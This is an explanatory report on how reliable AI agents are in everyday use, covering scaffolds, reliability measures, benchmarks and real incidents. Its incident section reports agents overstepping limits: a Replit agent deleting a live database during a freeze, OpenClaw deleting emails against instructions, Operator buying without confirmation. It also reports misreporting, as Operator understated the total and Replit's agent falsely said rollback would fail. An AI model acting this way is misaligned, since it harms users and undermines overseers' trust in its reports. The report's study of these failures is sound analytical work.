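# Reliability and predictability of multi-agent and general-purpose AI systems in everyday use

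## What are these systems, and what does it mean for one to be reliable?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking actions chosen by a large language model. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text piece by piece. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. A model alone can only answer, while an agent can also search a database, send an email, edit a file or pay for something, then read the result and continue the task.

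People who give an agent a task want to know how often it succeeds and whether they can count on it this time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, which covered invented facts, wrong answers and the work of checking for both.

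### How an agent changes a flight

The word "agent" has no single agreed meaning. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang use it only for systems in which the model directs its own steps. If programmers have fixed the steps in advance, they call the system a workflow. They add that most agents have a simple design, in which a model uses tools in a loop. The model reads everything so far and picks an action, then software carries it out and returns the result to the model.

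Changing a flight booking shows the loop at work. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a mock airline service desk for testing agents, with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations, 13 tools and a written set of rules. At such a desk, moving a traveller from a morning flight to an afternoon one goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives the traveller's message, along with the airline's rules and a description of each tool. It replies with a request for the traveller's user ID and reservation number.
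2. With the number in hand, the model writes a tool call: a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here, the one that looks up reservations) and fills in the details. The model cannot open the database itself. The surrounding software runs the lookup and adds the record to the text that the model reads next.
3. The record shows the fare class. The rules forbid any change of flight on a basic economy ticket, so for such a ticket the agent should refuse, and perhaps offer to cancel and rebook if the cancellation rules allow it. With an ordinary economy ticket it can go on.
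4. The model calls a search tool for the same route and reads the list of flights, seats and prices that comes back.
5. The traveller picks an afternoon flight and names a card for the price difference. The agent must now set out the details of the change and wait for an explicit "yes".
6. After the "yes", the model calls the tool that rewrites the reservation, reads the result and confirms the change to the traveller. That completes one run, meaning one full attempt at the task. If the errand drags on, the software ends it after 30 actions.

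The model chooses its steps as it goes, without a script. In a booking run that Yao and colleagues reproduce, the traveller turns down both direct flights because they leave too early, and the model switches to searching for connections. This freedom also allows mistakes. The tool that changes reservations does not check the fare class, so a model that fails to apply the basic economy rule can make a change that the airline forbids, and the traveller would still get a normal-looking confirmation.

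### What the scaffold adds to the model

The scaffold is the software that runs the lookups, keeps the conversation and counts to 30. Many engineers now call it a "harness", and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) treats the two words as synonyms. For example, in Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), the programming agent Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

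Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide this layer into eight parts:

- planning, including when to stop
- context and memory
- tools
- standing instructions
- a sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically reach
- permissions, which set what it may do without asking
- checks and logs
- the machinery for retries, time limits and saved progress

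They separate the sandbox from permissions because each can fail while the other holds. An agent confined to the airline's booking system can still cancel the wrong reservation without asking anyone. Standing instructions are weaker than either, since they are only text that the model reads. At the mock airline, the tool returns an error if a payment card is missing from the traveller's profile, whatever the model has written, but the ban on changing basic economy flights exists only as a sentence in the rules.

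The scaffold also affects how much a model can do. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. The difference is only one task against six, and the test did not match computing effort between the scaffolds, so the sixfold ratio is less reliable than it sounds. They also cite a more controlled comparison on 169 programming tasks, in which a package of scaffold changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. A scaffold update can therefore change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* explains, so the model's name only partly identifies the system a person is using.

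### General-purpose systems and teams of agents

The agent at the mock service desk works for one airline and does one kind of job. A general-purpose system is an assistant or agent offered for many kinds of task. Such a system may also gain access to an airline's services. In October 2026, Southwest Airlines launched a plugin that lets travellers look for flights inside ChatGPT (Falconer, 2026, *Southwest Airlines launches ChatGPT plugin to help travellers discover and shop*). A month later, United Airlines announced that it would block AI agents from booking tickets for travellers, citing data privacy and regulatory compliance (Vasile, 2026, *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*). The ban also covers outside agents that handle existing reservations (Menon, 2026, *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*). Whether a traveller can delegate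 the errand above therefore depends on whose agent it is and which airline they are flying with.

A multi-agent system has several agents that divide a task and pass messages or results to each other. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, draw the line at the number of separate decision-makers, so a model that reviews its own draft still counts as a single agent. They compare four ways to arrange a team. Suppose that three agents plan a holiday, with one looking for flights, one for hotels and one for trains:

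| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | How the plan comes together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent reports to a collecting step, and to nobody else | The collecting step joins the three answers without comparing them |
| Centralised | A lead agent, or orchestrator, exchanges messages with each worker | The lead agent hands out the work, reviews the results and can ask for another round |
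| Decentralised | Every agent exchanges messages with every other | The agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus |
| Hybrid | The lead agent exchanges messages with each worker, and some workers with each other | The lead agent combines the results after the workers have compared theirs |

A single agent keeps the whole history of the task in one place. A team of agents has to condense that history into messages, and details can be lost at each handoff, when one agent passes a summary or partial result to another. In the independent arrangement, no step would catch a hotel booking that starts the night before the flight lands.

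### Two assistants, both right 90% of the time

Accuracy is the average share of tasks that a system completes correctly. Two assistants could each handle the same 100 flight changes and get 90 right. Assistant A always fails on the ten trips that involve a second airline, and only on those. Assistant B fails on ten trips with no pattern, and if it handles the same 100 again, it fails on a different ten.

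A test that reports only average success gives Assistant A and Assistant B the same score, although they fail in different ways. Assistant A fails on two-airline trips, so a travel office can send those to a human clerk and let it handle the rest. Assistant B's failures follow no such pattern, so the office has to check all hundred trips to find the ten that failed. Assistant A is also easier to repair because its failures all occur on one kind of trip. With Assistant B, a second try will usually work, provided that somebody notices the failure and the first try did no damage.

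Assistants A and B differ in reliability, which means how consistent, robust and predictable a system's behaviour is, and how limited the harm from its failures is, apart from its accuracy. Two systems with equal accuracy can differ this much as long as they still make mistakes. An assistant that was right every time would also be perfectly consistent, so one could argue that the distinction is temporary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but they find that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks.

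### Four dimensions from safety engineering

In *New Paper*, an essay for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan start from the idea of a reliable coworker, someone who consistently gets the same task right, copes with imperfect conditions, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix. The Princeton group found the same four concerns, under different names, in the standards of aviation, nuclear power, car making and other fields where a failure can kill people, and turned them into twelve measures for agents. Most of the everyday cases below are adapted from their invented examples.

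Consistency means getting the same outcome when the same task runs again under the same conditions. A reactor's protection system must respond identically every time conditions call for a shutdown. Likewise, an airline's refund agent must give the same answer to two customers with identical tickets. An agent that approves a request on three tries out of five and denies it on the others is inconsistent, and exposes the airline to complaints and perhaps a lawsuit. The amount of work can also vary. The same data analysis might take three tool calls on one run and 47 on the next.

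Carmakers test a vehicle's robustness by checking how it responds to failed sensors and bad weather. An agent is robust if it maintains its performance when wording, data formats or tools change in ways that should not matter. If one traveller asks for a flight on "Friday morning" and a colleague asks for the same flight on "Friday AM", the agent should book them on the same plane. It should also book the same flight if the airline's database changes how it writes dates. If a flight search times out, the agent should try again rather than wrongly report that no flights exist. Deliberate attacks, such as instructions that someone plants in a web page to hijack an agent, are a different problem from these accidental faults.

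The third concern is predictability, or how well someone can foresee success or failure. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each. Nobody has such a catalogue for a general-purpose agent, so much of the research studies the confidence the agent reports, which can be good or bad in two separate ways.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual rate of success. It should succeed at about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Suppose a programming team automatically blocks any code change when a review agent reports more than 85% confidence that the change contains a bug. If the warnings the agent gives with 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, the rule will block many changes that have no bug.

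Discrimination means giving higher confidence to the tasks that succeed than to those that fail. Assistant B could report 90% confidence on every request and be perfectly calibrated, but its reports wouldn't help anyone find the ten failures. A poorly calibrated agent can still be useful if it discriminates well. If its figures all run 20 points too high but still rank the tasks correctly by their chance of success, an office can accept the half with the highest confidence and check the rest.

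Bounded severity of failure concerns how bad a system's failures are. Aviation regulators require the worst failures to be the rarest, and aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Two agents that tidy up a company's files might both succeed on 80% of tasks, but one occasionally puts a document in the wrong folder while the other occasionally deletes documents for good. Breaking a rule also counts, even if it causes no harm, as when an agent skips an identity check and the caller turns out to be genuine. Rabanser and colleagues call this dimension "safety", in a narrow sense. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because averaging would give a reassuring result to an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

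Engineering ideas about reliability apply only partly to AI agents. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, they need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will operate in. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that all three are unsettled for agents. An agent can reach the right outcome by a forbidden route, a general-purpose system can receive almost any request, and the websites and tools around it keep changing. The four dimensions can be used to compare agents, but they do not provide the kind of guarantee that an aircraft certificate does. They also leave out uptime and ease of repair, which depend largely on the computers that serve the model.

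### Who checks the output

How much unreliability people can tolerate depends on whether a person reviews an agent's output before it takes effect, as in augmentation, or the output takes effect directly, as in automation. A programmer can delete a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this human review for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their flaws. When a customer-service agent wrongly cancels a booking, the seat may be gone before anyone checks. Assistant B, whose 10% of errors follow no pattern, could still save a careful clerk some time, but it would be a poor choice for handling bookings unsupervised.

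Requiring an explicit "yes" before a flight change adds a step of augmentation to an otherwise automated task. How much this protects the person depends on what they know and what they check. Yao and colleagues also built a mock online shop, with another language model playing the customer. In one run, the customer approved an exchange without knowing that the shop allowed only one per order, and so could not exchange a second item. In another, the customer asked for a dimmer lamp and then approved one as bright as the old one, although the confirmation message listed the brightness of both.

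In creative work, people often want variation. A brainstorming tool that returned the same ideas every time would be perfectly consistent but of little use. However, people want the ideas to vary and little else. Someone who asks for ten slogans today and again tomorrow hopes for different ones, but both times expects ten, in the right language and about the right product.

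## What has gone wrong in everyday use?

The best-documented failures of AI systems in ordinary use are chatbots giving wrong official information and agents taking actions that nobody approved.

### Chatbots that gave wrong answers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, where the policy excluded completed trips. Moffatt bought two full-fare flights, applied for a refund within a week and did not get it.

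In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had earlier admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, and offered a $200 coupon.

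No safeguard kept the chatbot's answers in line with a policy page one click away. Of the four dimensions of reliability, the case best fits predictability, because Moffatt had no reason to suspect that one part of the site was less accurate than another. It doesn't show whether the chatbot was consistent, because nobody knows what it told other customers. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it is also unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The case is therefore better evidence of who pays for a wrong answer than of how language models fail.

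New York City launched an AI chatbot in autumn 2023 so that business owners could check local rules, but it got many questions wrong. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the chatbot told users that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in the city.

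The reporters also happened to run a small test of the chatbot's consistency, according to an article by The Markup that HackerNoon republished. One reporter asked whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers and got the correct answer, yes. Ten colleagues asked the same question and were all told no. The chatbot was inconsistent, but a consistent one might have given all eleven the wrong answer. Its unpredictability was the bigger problem, because it gave false answers confidently and a shopkeeper could not tell which ones to check.

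New York City left its chatbot online, Offenhartz reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* (2024). Mayor Eric Adams said it needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). Officials corrected some answers, narrowed the range of questions and warned users not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. With that warning, little of the chatbot's original purpose remained. Its foundations alone had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. Nobody knows whether any business broke the law by following its advice. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by 4 February.

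### Agents that acted without approval

Operator was an early consumer agent from OpenAI that used a web browser on the user's behalf. In its launch announcement, OpenAI told users to "simply describe the task" and let Operator handle the rest. In early 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He gave it an address and logged it in to grocery services, which had credit cards on file.

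In Fowler's account, which the NZ Herald republished, Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one shop, but the shop had a $20 minimum order. Operator then switched to the delivery service Instacart. Fowler walked away from the computer, and a few minutes later the credit card app showed a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added delivery, service and priority fees, a bag charge and a tip. The total was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, but Operator reported it as $19.68.

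OpenAI's rules required Operator to get the user's confirmation before buying anything. The company acknowledged that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, and promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. It also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That wording suggests a failure of consistency, with the safeguard working on most runs but not all. The purchase was also a failure of bounded severity, because spending money without permission breaks a rule however small the sum.

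A few months later, an agent did much more damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SFist (2025), told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

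Lemkin then asked about restoring the data, and the agent said a rollback would not work. He tried it anyway and recovered the database. The main failure was one of severity, since the agent took a destructive step that Lemkin had forbidden. The false answer about the rollback was a failure of predictability, and it could have made the loss permanent if he had believed it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which many reports repeated. A model can write this whatever the real cause was, so the statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

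Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, according to NDTV. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. Separating the databases is the most important of these changes because it does not depend on the model following an instruction.

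In a similar failure in February 2026, OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its owner's computer, deleted more than 200 emails from the personal inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). OpenClaw had handled a small test inbox well for weeks before she used it on her larger, real one. Yue couldn't stop the deletions from her phone and had to run to the computer.

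According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said that the instruction disappeared during context compaction, when the scaffold condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model has room to continue. A larger inbox should not affect whether an agent asks before deleting, so this was a failure of robustness as well as severity. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reported that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". That is a little harsh, since she had tested the agent first, on an inbox that was probably too small to trigger compaction.

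All three agents had access that let them do things they were not supposed to do. Operator could reach saved credit cards, Replit's agent could write to the live database, and OpenClaw could delete email. Fortune (2026) reported a more serious case that year, in which several OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and four other services. Because this was not an everyday task, it is poor evidence of how a team of agents would handle one.

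### Why incidents cannot give a failure rate

People heard about these failures partly because of who suffered them. Fowler had a newspaper column and Lemkin had a large professional following. Yue's job is to make AI systems do what people want, which made her deleted emails newsworthy. A person with no audience who loses 200 emails may tell nobody, and some users never notice an agent's mistakes.

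Successes are even less likely to make the news. In the week of the egg purchase, Operator also booked Fowler a restaurant table and changed a Facebook privacy setting. A consultant Goldman interviewed had an agent arrange a dry-cleaning pickup by email, watch for the collection through a doorbell camera and report when it was done. *AI agents are here for real this time* (Axios, 2026) describes its reporter's use of agents for expense reports, hair appointments and stolen parcels. Incident databases do not list such errands, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from a list of failures without knowing how many times people tried.

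The records also contain errors. An AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) mentions permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US standards agency, says New York's chatbot gave ten journalists different answers, but The Markup reported that all ten got the same answer. The AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails from Yue's inbox, while Goldman's article says the whole inbox was deleted.

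The Princeton submission recommends a reporting system like aviation's, with each incident labelled by the dimension of reliability that failed. The labels would make causes easier to compare. To produce a failure rate, the system would also need to count the tasks agents attempt, as aviation counts flights.

### How often agents finish paid work

Tests that give agents a fixed set of jobs make it possible to calculate how often agents fail. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects, worth a combined $144,000, from 358 freelancers. Scale AI, which co-developed the index, reports that the median project took a human about 11.5 hours and paid $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and it passes only if human judges find its work at least as good as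 what the paid professional delivered.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Yanakiev (2026) found it still leading the table on 7 September. Part of the rise may come from a better scaffold, which gave the newer models a second agent that criticised each draft and sent it back for revision. The newer models could spend up to 24 hours on a project and use more than 30 professional programs, so lack of time or tools is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

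Success rates did not fall on projects that had taken humans longer, so the length of a job was a poor guide to whether an agent would succeed. Agents can finish some digital art or coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still cannot transcribe music well. Failures can also be hard to see. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges, who could open and inspect the files, passed 6.25%.

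Work that falls short of the index's high standard may still save a client time. Udari Sehwag, a researcher at Scale, says in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that agents can complete parts of a project but not reliably the whole. However, Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the projects are well defined and self-contained, unlike much professional work. Even a high score would therefore not mean that an agent could do a freelancer's entire job.

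### How often agents finish household chores

Chores are usually simpler than freelance commissions, and agents complete more of them. ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released with academic and industry partners in November 2026, has 100 tasks modelled on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers tested 12 models in five scaffolds, with 53,100 runs in total. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of the tasks.

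The tasks imitate the disorder of a real computer. *日常生活成AI最大考驗？* (張, 2026) describes a typical request as 43 words long, with 188 files that include old records, contradictory information and accounts with similar names. In one group of tasks, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect invoice payment on 40.3% of runs. Agents broke at least one safety requirement on 15.7% of all runs. Some tasks contain planted malicious instructions, so that figure does not measure only accidental faults.

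林 (2026) reports in *頂尖AI代理處理日常瑣事力不從心 測試顯示失敗率破三成* that AI agents failed in 79.5% of attempts to arrange for children to be collected from school. The researchers also ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks, well below its average success rate, so its results on many tasks varied between runs.

Other recent tests give broadly similar results, although their tasks and scoring differ too much for a ranking. *EverydayBench* (2026) set 77 tasks on the live web, such as planning trips and choosing products, and accepted any result that met criteria fixed in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each completing 42 tasks (54.55%). In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which used simulated users, three models completed 50%, 51% and 64% of errands by themselves.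 A purpose-built scaffold raised completion to about 70%, mostly because the models followed through better and took more care at checkout. Adding guardrails to the scaffold barely changed the completion rate.

*AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents failed nearly half the time when the payments company Visa had them shop for goods such as televisions and laptops. Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest. On ShellBench, which covers a wider range of chores, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 model averaged only 39.7% across five scaffolds. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the Muse assistant within six weeks of its October launch.

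## Why does a successful demonstration say so little about routine use?

A demonstration can prove that an agent is able to do a task, but it usually shows a single run on a task that the presenter picked and prepared. In routine use, the agent has to succeed every time, often on many tasks in a row, with whatever files and instructions people give it.

### One success in ten runs, or ten in ten

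A presenter can try several times and show the best attempt. An agent that succeeds on only 20% of its runs at a task has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. Researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of runs. It is a sensible measure when there is a way to identify a successful attempt. For example, a programmer with an automatic test for a piece of code can have an agent write ten versions and keep one that passes.

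An airline's customers each get one attempt, and all of them expect it to work. For such cases Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") in 2024, along with their mock service desks. It is the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. To estimate either measure, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then:

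- pass^k is the average of C(c, k) / C(n, k) over all tasks
- pass@k is 1 minus the average of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) over all tasks

Suppose an agent completes a task on four runs out of five, and k is 2. Five runs make ten different pairs, six of which contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, which is slightly too high because it effectively also pairs each run with itself.

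Average accuracy does not determine pass^k. Two assistants could both be right 90% of the time. If the first has a 90% chance of success on every task, it succeeds in all eight runs of a task only 43% of the time (0.9^8). If the second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The first does better on pass@8, which requires only one success in eight runs. It scores almost 100%, while the second still scores 90%. The first would therefore look better in demonstrations that allow retries, but would be much worse to rely on.

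Real agents fall between these extremes. In the mock shop that Yao and colleagues built, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so the model must have completed some tasks reliably. GPT-5 was similarly inconsistent across software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of them, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

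*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent that completes a task once can do so repeatedly, using OSWorld, a set of computer desktop tasks. Agent S3, a scaffold running GPT-5, attempted each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On the other 42% or so, it could therefore succeed in a demonstration and then fail on the same task. The study attributes this variation to chance, vague instructions and changes of plan.

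Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model in the same study, did better, but its success rate still dropped from 70% on a single run to 61% on three in a row. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents, also found a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model.

### Small failure rates add up

Even an agent that rarely fails on any one errand can fail at least once on most days. If it handles twenty errands a day and has a 95% chance of completing each, it will complete all twenty on only 36% of days. To complete all twenty on 95% of days, it would need to succeed on about 99.7% of errands.

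This arithmetic assumes that the failures are independent. If the agent always fails at one daily errand, every day includes a failure, but the person can do that errand themselves.

Errors also compound across the steps of a single errand, unless the agent notices and repairs them. If an errand has twenty steps, each with a 5% chance of an error, an agent that repairs none of its errors finishes correctly 36% of the time. Repairing half of them raises that to 60%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%. Recovering from errors can therefore matter as much as avoiding them.

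Agents are fairly good at recovering from errors they can see. When the Princeton researchers made tools fail on purpose, most agents coped well. A tool that times out returns an error message, which prompts the model to try again, but a request for the wrong lamp returns an ordinary confirmation that doesn't reveal the mistake. Yao and colleagues examined 36 runs that GPT-4o failed through its own fault, and found that 55% of the failures came from wrong details in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer.

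Stronger models may leave fewer visible errors to repair. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sorted the failed tool calls of three models. Calls too garbled for the software to read made up 30% of failures for a small Llama model, 7% for a larger one and less than 1% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of Gemini's failures were well-formed calls with the wrong contents.

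### Does failure grow steadily with the length of a task?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed four times in five. METR typically runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success against task length, and reads both horizons off the curve. A two-hour horizon indicates the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and the agent may finish them in much less than two hours.

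Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of these results in which an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time. As with radioactive decay, this constant risk gives each agent a half-life, H, which equals its 50% horizon. The chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/H, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

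The horizon for any success rate p is then ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes or less.

Ord also worked out how long users would have to wait for dependable versions of what they see in demonstrations. Horizons were then doubling every seven months, so the 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50% horizon. With the four-month doubling time reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the wait would be about two years.

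METR's published pairs of horizons make it possible to test the predicted ratio of 0.32. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives those for the two OpenAI models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the risk is constant | METR's 80% horizon | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
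| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

All three fall short of the prediction, although Ord considered the gap for Claude to be within the margin of error. Later data show the same pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves to the ten models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. For nine of them, the fitted 80% horizon was at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. If the curves held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be less than about a hundredth of the 50% horizon, which is even shorter than Ord's model predicts.

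The horizons of the newest models are too uncertain for a precise test. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). There are few very long tasks, and METR often has to estimate how long they would take a person. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

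The low ratios mean that, for a given 50% horizon, agents fail more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than a constant risk of failure implies. Zhao recounts that Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk in 2026 and concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. It would fall if, for example, agents got better at catching their own errors once they understood a job.

Zhao shows that the curve cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its average success is 38% on four-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, doubling the length would have cut 38% to about 15%. The risk is constant within every task, but it seems to fall because the agent's remaining successes come mostly from the easier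 kind.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. For several strong models, it seemed to rise. However, this interpretation assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps done alone.

Zhao tested this assumption on a chain of small sums and found it false. The open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right on 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but on only 573 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the difference seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the request. Restarting at step 25 with the correct intermediate value brought the error rate back down. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents, but the result is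 a reason for caution about demonstrations that show only part of a job.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from two minutes to thirty, a range that includes many everyday errands. Ord's model is still a useful warning that a 50% success rate on long tasks implies dependable work only on much shorter ones, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular ten-minute errand will succeed.

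### Rehearsed requests and tidy tasks

A presenter usually knows which wording works. Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving their three models 150 requests that required the right tools with the right details. They set the models' randomness to its minimum and repeated every request ten times in the same words. The outcome changed on at most 2.7% of the requests.

Harmless changes to the prompt, such as adding a line telling the model to use the tools provided, moved average accuracy by at most two percentage points but considerably changed which tasks passed. A request that worked in rehearsal would probably work again in the demonstration, but it might fail for a customer who phrased it differently. Results were stable when the wording was repeated in short exchanges like these, but agents on longer tasks vary much more between runs, as the OSWorld results show.

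The files and accounts in a demonstration are also often tidy. OpenClaw worked for weeks on Summer Yue's small test inbox before it deleted emails from her real one. Many benchmarks, the standard task sets researchers use to compare AI systems, are tidy too. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, since each is self-contained and has a clear goal that software can check. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when the scoring considered the quality of the whole result. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the programming benchmark SWE-bench, because of poor quality or broken conventions.

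METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that one task required models to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Progress continued at an exponential pace on tasks that software can check.

The gap between benchmarks and office work could be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that projected 80% horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure for work inside the company and 41 times Google's. The exact multiples deserve little weight because Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations, not METR measurements. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's finding that messier work is harder for agents.

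### When the test itself is wrong

Benchmarks can also flatter an agent by giving away the answers. The Princeton researchers found this problem in their own setup for GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that often require web searches. The agent could reach the answers in three ways:

- The folder that held each question's input file also held the correct answer.
- The names of attached files' folders included "GAIA", which told the agent what test it was taking and so what to search for.
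- Copies of the answers were online, and in many cases the agent went straight to one.

The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common sites that host copies. They also found faults that had made agents look worse than they were, such as a missing piece of software that had caused the agent to fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet.

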